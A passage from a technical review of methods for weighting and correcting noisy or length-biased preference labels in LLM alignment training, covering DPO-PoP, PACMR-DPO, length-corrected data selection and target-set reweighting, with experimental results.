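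The contribution of the strength labels is less clear. Chittepu and colleagues tested it by corrupting the labels, mostly in comparisons between similar strengths. At the highest noise setting, two preferences that differ in strength by 2 get the right label only 53% of the time. Yet the win rate with random sampling was 59% at this setting and 56% at the lowest noise setting, and accuracy with iterative sampling was 84% and 81%, respectively. Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that much of the gain comes from having a margin at all, or from training on more examples. But the win rate fell when they flipped strength labels uniformly at random.

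A smaller experiment raises the same doubt. With 7,500 comparisons, random sampling had a win rate of 57%, below the 60% for rating margins. It reached 77% only with four or eight times as many comparisons. On the full dataset, a second pass over the data didn't bring any of the other methods up to DPO-PoP's 62.4%, so extra training can't fully explain its lead.

None of these experiments used human comparisons of preference strength. UltraFeedback's ratings come from language models, and GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons in a second test with 5,000 pairs. In that test, DPO-PoP with random sampling had a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for rating margins. The judge only decides which of two preferences is stronger, and the size of each margin is still the model's own gap.

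Whether this limits a bias depends on the judge. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the longer response won 600 times and plain training learns a score difference of 0.405. If the judge of strength ignores length, random sampling raises the difference to about 0.48, compared with 0.81 when each pair's margin equals its own gap. If the judge always rates a preference as stronger when the longer response won, the difference keeps growing until it passes 10, the upper limit on the margin.

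*ResponseRank* (2025) infers preference strength from noisy signals such as response times and agreement among annotators, and compares them only within similar groups. Suppose one annotator needs 5 seconds for a clear choice and 20 for a close one, while another needs 30 and 90. In a single ranking, the second annotator's clear choice would look weaker than the first annotator's close one, but the order within each annotator's pairs is right. These signals can come from people instead of a model. However, the grouping has to remove everything else that affects the signal, such as the extra time it takes to read long responses.

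### Learning weights from reworded prompts

A verdict on two responses should not change when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use this idea to learn how much each pair should count. Their method, PACMR-DPO, gives a small neural network two numbers for each pair, the implicit reward gap Δ and the sum of the two implicit rewards. The network returns a and b, which set the pair's weight:

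w = σ(a · Δ + b).

At the start a is 1 and b is 0. Every ten training steps, the procedure revises the network as follows.

1. It makes a trial update of the language model with the current weights.
2. The trial model picks a winner in other pairs, without using their labels. The procedure keeps the pairs in which the winner's probability is at least 60%.
3. It swaps each prompt for a version translated into Chinese and back, and computes the loss for the same winner.
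4. It changes the network so that training pairs which help to lower this second loss get more weight, and then repeats the update with the new weights.

Calculating the last step exactly would take a lot of memory, so the procedure shifts the language model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the second loss and measures how each training pair's loss changes.

Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights can undo label noise completely. In the example used for ROPO, people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but random label swaps reduce A's recorded win rate to 62%. If each label favoring A gets 2.45 times the weight of one favoring B, the rate returns to 80%. But the proof tests the weights on clean labels, and PACMR-DPO replaces those with labels from the model itself, so the theorem doesn't cover the method as used.

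The experiments used Llama-2-7B, trained on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF with some labels randomly swapped. The table gives the percentage of 800 comparisons won against plain DPO, with GPT-5.1 as judge. Ties were common, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement.

| Data and share of labels swapped | Fixed weight σ(Δ) | Weights learned from clean labels | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 55.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
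| Summaries, 30% | 61.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.4 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 62.6 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 63.9 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 37.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 |

The learned weights beat the fixed rule in five of six cases and do about as well as weights learned from clean labels, which is a good result for a method that needs no trusted labels. However, the clean sets were small, with 256 pairs for summaries and 512 for HH-RLHF, and their labels were the original ones except where three language models all classified them as wrong.

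The weights also distinguish swapped pairs from the others less well as noise rises. With 20% of the summary labels swapped, the average weight was 0.33 for swapped pairs and 0.72 for the others. With 40% swapped on HH-RLHF, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.52. The method still won more comparisons than it lost in that setting (40.6% against 16.6%), but Chowdhury and colleagues' single-rate correction won slightly more, at 41.4%.

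### A bias that survives rewording

These experiments added only random errors. A consistent bias is a much harder case. Rewording changes only the prompt, so a model that always prefers the longer response would pass the test every time. The second loss also keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the winner it picked, so the test can favour weights that strengthen the bias.

The starting rule already does this in the example with 1,000 pairs. With a weight of σ(Δ), the push on a pair is σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ), which is the same at gaps of 0.4 and −0.4. The 600 pairs won by the longer response therefore always outweigh the other 400, and the preference for length grows until training stops. ROPO's added loss term has the same push and effect. The learned weights can depart from this rule, but Qu and colleagues found they mostly kept rising with the gap.

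Their own check of the rewording shows how much a consistency test can miss. They trained a model on the original HH-RLHF labels and looked at the verdicts it gave a probability of at least 60%. Rewording left 97.2% of these verdicts unchanged, but only 75.6% matched the original label. So at least 21.6% of the verdicts were stable but contradicted the label, and these made up at least 88% of all the contradictions. For summaries, at least 11.4% of the verdicts were stable but contradicted the label.

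Qu and colleagues reasonably take the stability as evidence that translation preserves the prompt's meaning. It also means that almost none of the contradictions would fail a consistency test. Many of the contradicted HH-RLHF labels may well be wrong, and in those cases the model's preference should override the label. But a consistency test can't separate those cases from ones where the model has a consistent bias.

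A test must vary length to expose a preference for it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did by rewriting responses. Qu and colleagues avoided rewriting because it could change which response is better. Their concern is valid, since the added text may be useful.

Ties judged by people avoid some of this. If people call a long and a short response equally good, a soft label of 0.5 teaches the model that the extra length was worth nothing in that case. Adding 1,000 such ties to the 1,000 pairs would halve the score difference, from 0.405 to 0.20. Cohere used the same target for trusted ties when training Command A. But the ties have to come from people who are not swayed by length, or the extra pairs will carry the same bias.

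### Correcting the estimator for length

A developer who already suspects a particular bias can try to remove it from the estimator before using its gaps. Zhang and colleagues do this for length in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*. Their method keeps the pairs whose labels agree best with the reward models for other qualities. To measure agreement, it scales every gap to between −1 and 1 and adds up the gaps from those models. For example, if a pair has an honesty label and the other three models give gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1.1.

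This exposes a mistake that affects only one quality. But if the labels for every quality favour long answers, all the reward models will share that preference and agree with each other. The length correction is meant to prevent this, and it has two parts.

The first part changes the mix of training pairs for the reward models. If the longer response won a share f of the pairs, the new share is

new share = e^(f/τ) / [e^(f/τ) + e^((1 − f)/τ)].

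With f = 0.6 and a temperature τ of 1, the new share is 55%, which lowers the reward model's score difference for length from 0.405 to 0.2. A higher temperature brings the share closer to one half, while a low one moves it further away. At τ = 0.1, the share would rise to 88%.

The second part subtracts a penalty, ρ times the difference in length, from the gap. This cancels in a fully trained model because the penalty appears in both the loss and the final gap. If the labels support a length preference of 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1, the model learns a raw gap of 0.3, and subtracting the penalty returns it to 0.2. Adding the term in training instead of subtracting it, then leaving it out afterwards, would reduce the preference to 0.1. The developer would still have to choose ρ, because they can't tell from the labels alone how much of a preference for length is deserved.

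Results still got worse without the penalty, perhaps because the small reward models had not fully learned the effect of length.

The selection itself works well. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the chosen 30% of UltraFeedback had a length-corrected win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.6% for a random 30% and 21.1% for all pairs. Using the same totals as margins on every pair gave 24.7%. Selecting with the dataset's actual ratings instead of the reward models gave 25.4%, so the reward models added little beyond what the ratings contained. However, the reward models need only one label per pair, whereas the ratings cover every quality of every response.

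### Weighting pairs by their effect on a target set

A developer can also base the weights on trusted pairs instead of reward gaps. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) weights each training pair by whether it improves a reward model's predictions on a small target set. Every pair starts with a weight of 1. The procedure trains a reward model for part of a run, usually a tenth, and then calculates how slightly increasing each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the target set.

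This calculation differentiates through every update in that part of the run, unlike the influence functions that Min and colleagues used. The method raises the weight of pairs that would have lowered the target loss and reduces the weight of the rest, to a minimum of zero, so it can drop a pair but never flip it. Training then continues with the new weights. At the end of a run, the model starts again from scratch and the pair weights carry over, usually for five to ten runs.

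The main training set had 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. One target set covered science, maths and coding. Some of its labels came from annotators with relevant qualifications, and others depended on whether a maths solution was correct. With equal weights, a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model had a loss of 0.663 on held-out pairs of this kind, slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. That raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label from about 52% to 57%, so the model improved a good deal but was still weak.

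In a separate comparison, the method reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three methods that estimate each pair's effect and keep only the highest-scoring pairs.

The target set can be small. Driss and colleagues had a fixed number of science, maths and coding pairs, and got the best results when they reserved 250 as the target and trained on the rest, rather than training on all of them or reserving all of them.

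The weights also help with labels from a model. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with Arena's users on 68% of pairs. Adding 110,000 pairs labeled by Gemini to 45,000 labeled by humans made an unweighted reward model worse at predicting preferences on expert prompts. With learned weights, the combined set did better than the human-labeled pairs alone.

Learning a weight for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts the weight from text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the prompt and the two responses. The rule did about as well as separate weights, and it still helped when they applied it to new pairs and to reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. It adds separate contributions from the prompt and each response, so it can't account for whether an answer fits its question. Its success suggests that much of the gain comes from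 finding relevant kinds of text rather than individual wrong labels.

A target set can correct a consistent bias, which a consistency test cannot do. Driss and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in linear regression, where half of the training labels are correct and the other half contain a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. Their procedure picks the subset of the training data that gives the lowest error on a few correctly labelled target examples. The effect of the bias disappears as the training set grows, but it remains if one trains on all the data and then fine-tunes on the target examples. The proof assumes a search through every possible subset of a given size, which is impossible in practice.

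The result also requires the target labels to be free of the bias. In the example with 1,000 pairs, if longer and shorter responses win equally often in the target set, ideal weights make each of the 400 labels for the shorter response count 1.5 times as much as each of the other 600, and the preference for length disappears. If the longer response also wins 60% of the target pairs, equal weights are already ideal and the bias stays at 0.405.

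The target can also be a ranking instead of a set of pairs. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights so that the reward model would rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's users. Over nine tests on chatbots left out of the target, the median correlation with the users' ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The users' ranking comes from their votes, so it reflects any taste most of them share, including a taste for long answers.

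A small target set is also easy to overfit. When Driss and colleagues used 3,000 expert pairs as the target, the loss on held-out pairs fell and then rose, while the loss on the target kept falling. They used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop.

Selecting data for a target can create a new bias. The shorter response had won in 40% of all the Arena pairs, but in 81% of the tenth that one of the three competing methods ranked highest. A reward model trained on that tenth had a loss of 1.74, far worse than random guessing. (The paper's main text says the skew favours longer responses, but its counts show the opposite.) Driss and colleagues did not publish the same count for their own weights, so it is unknown whether those weights also shift the preference for length.
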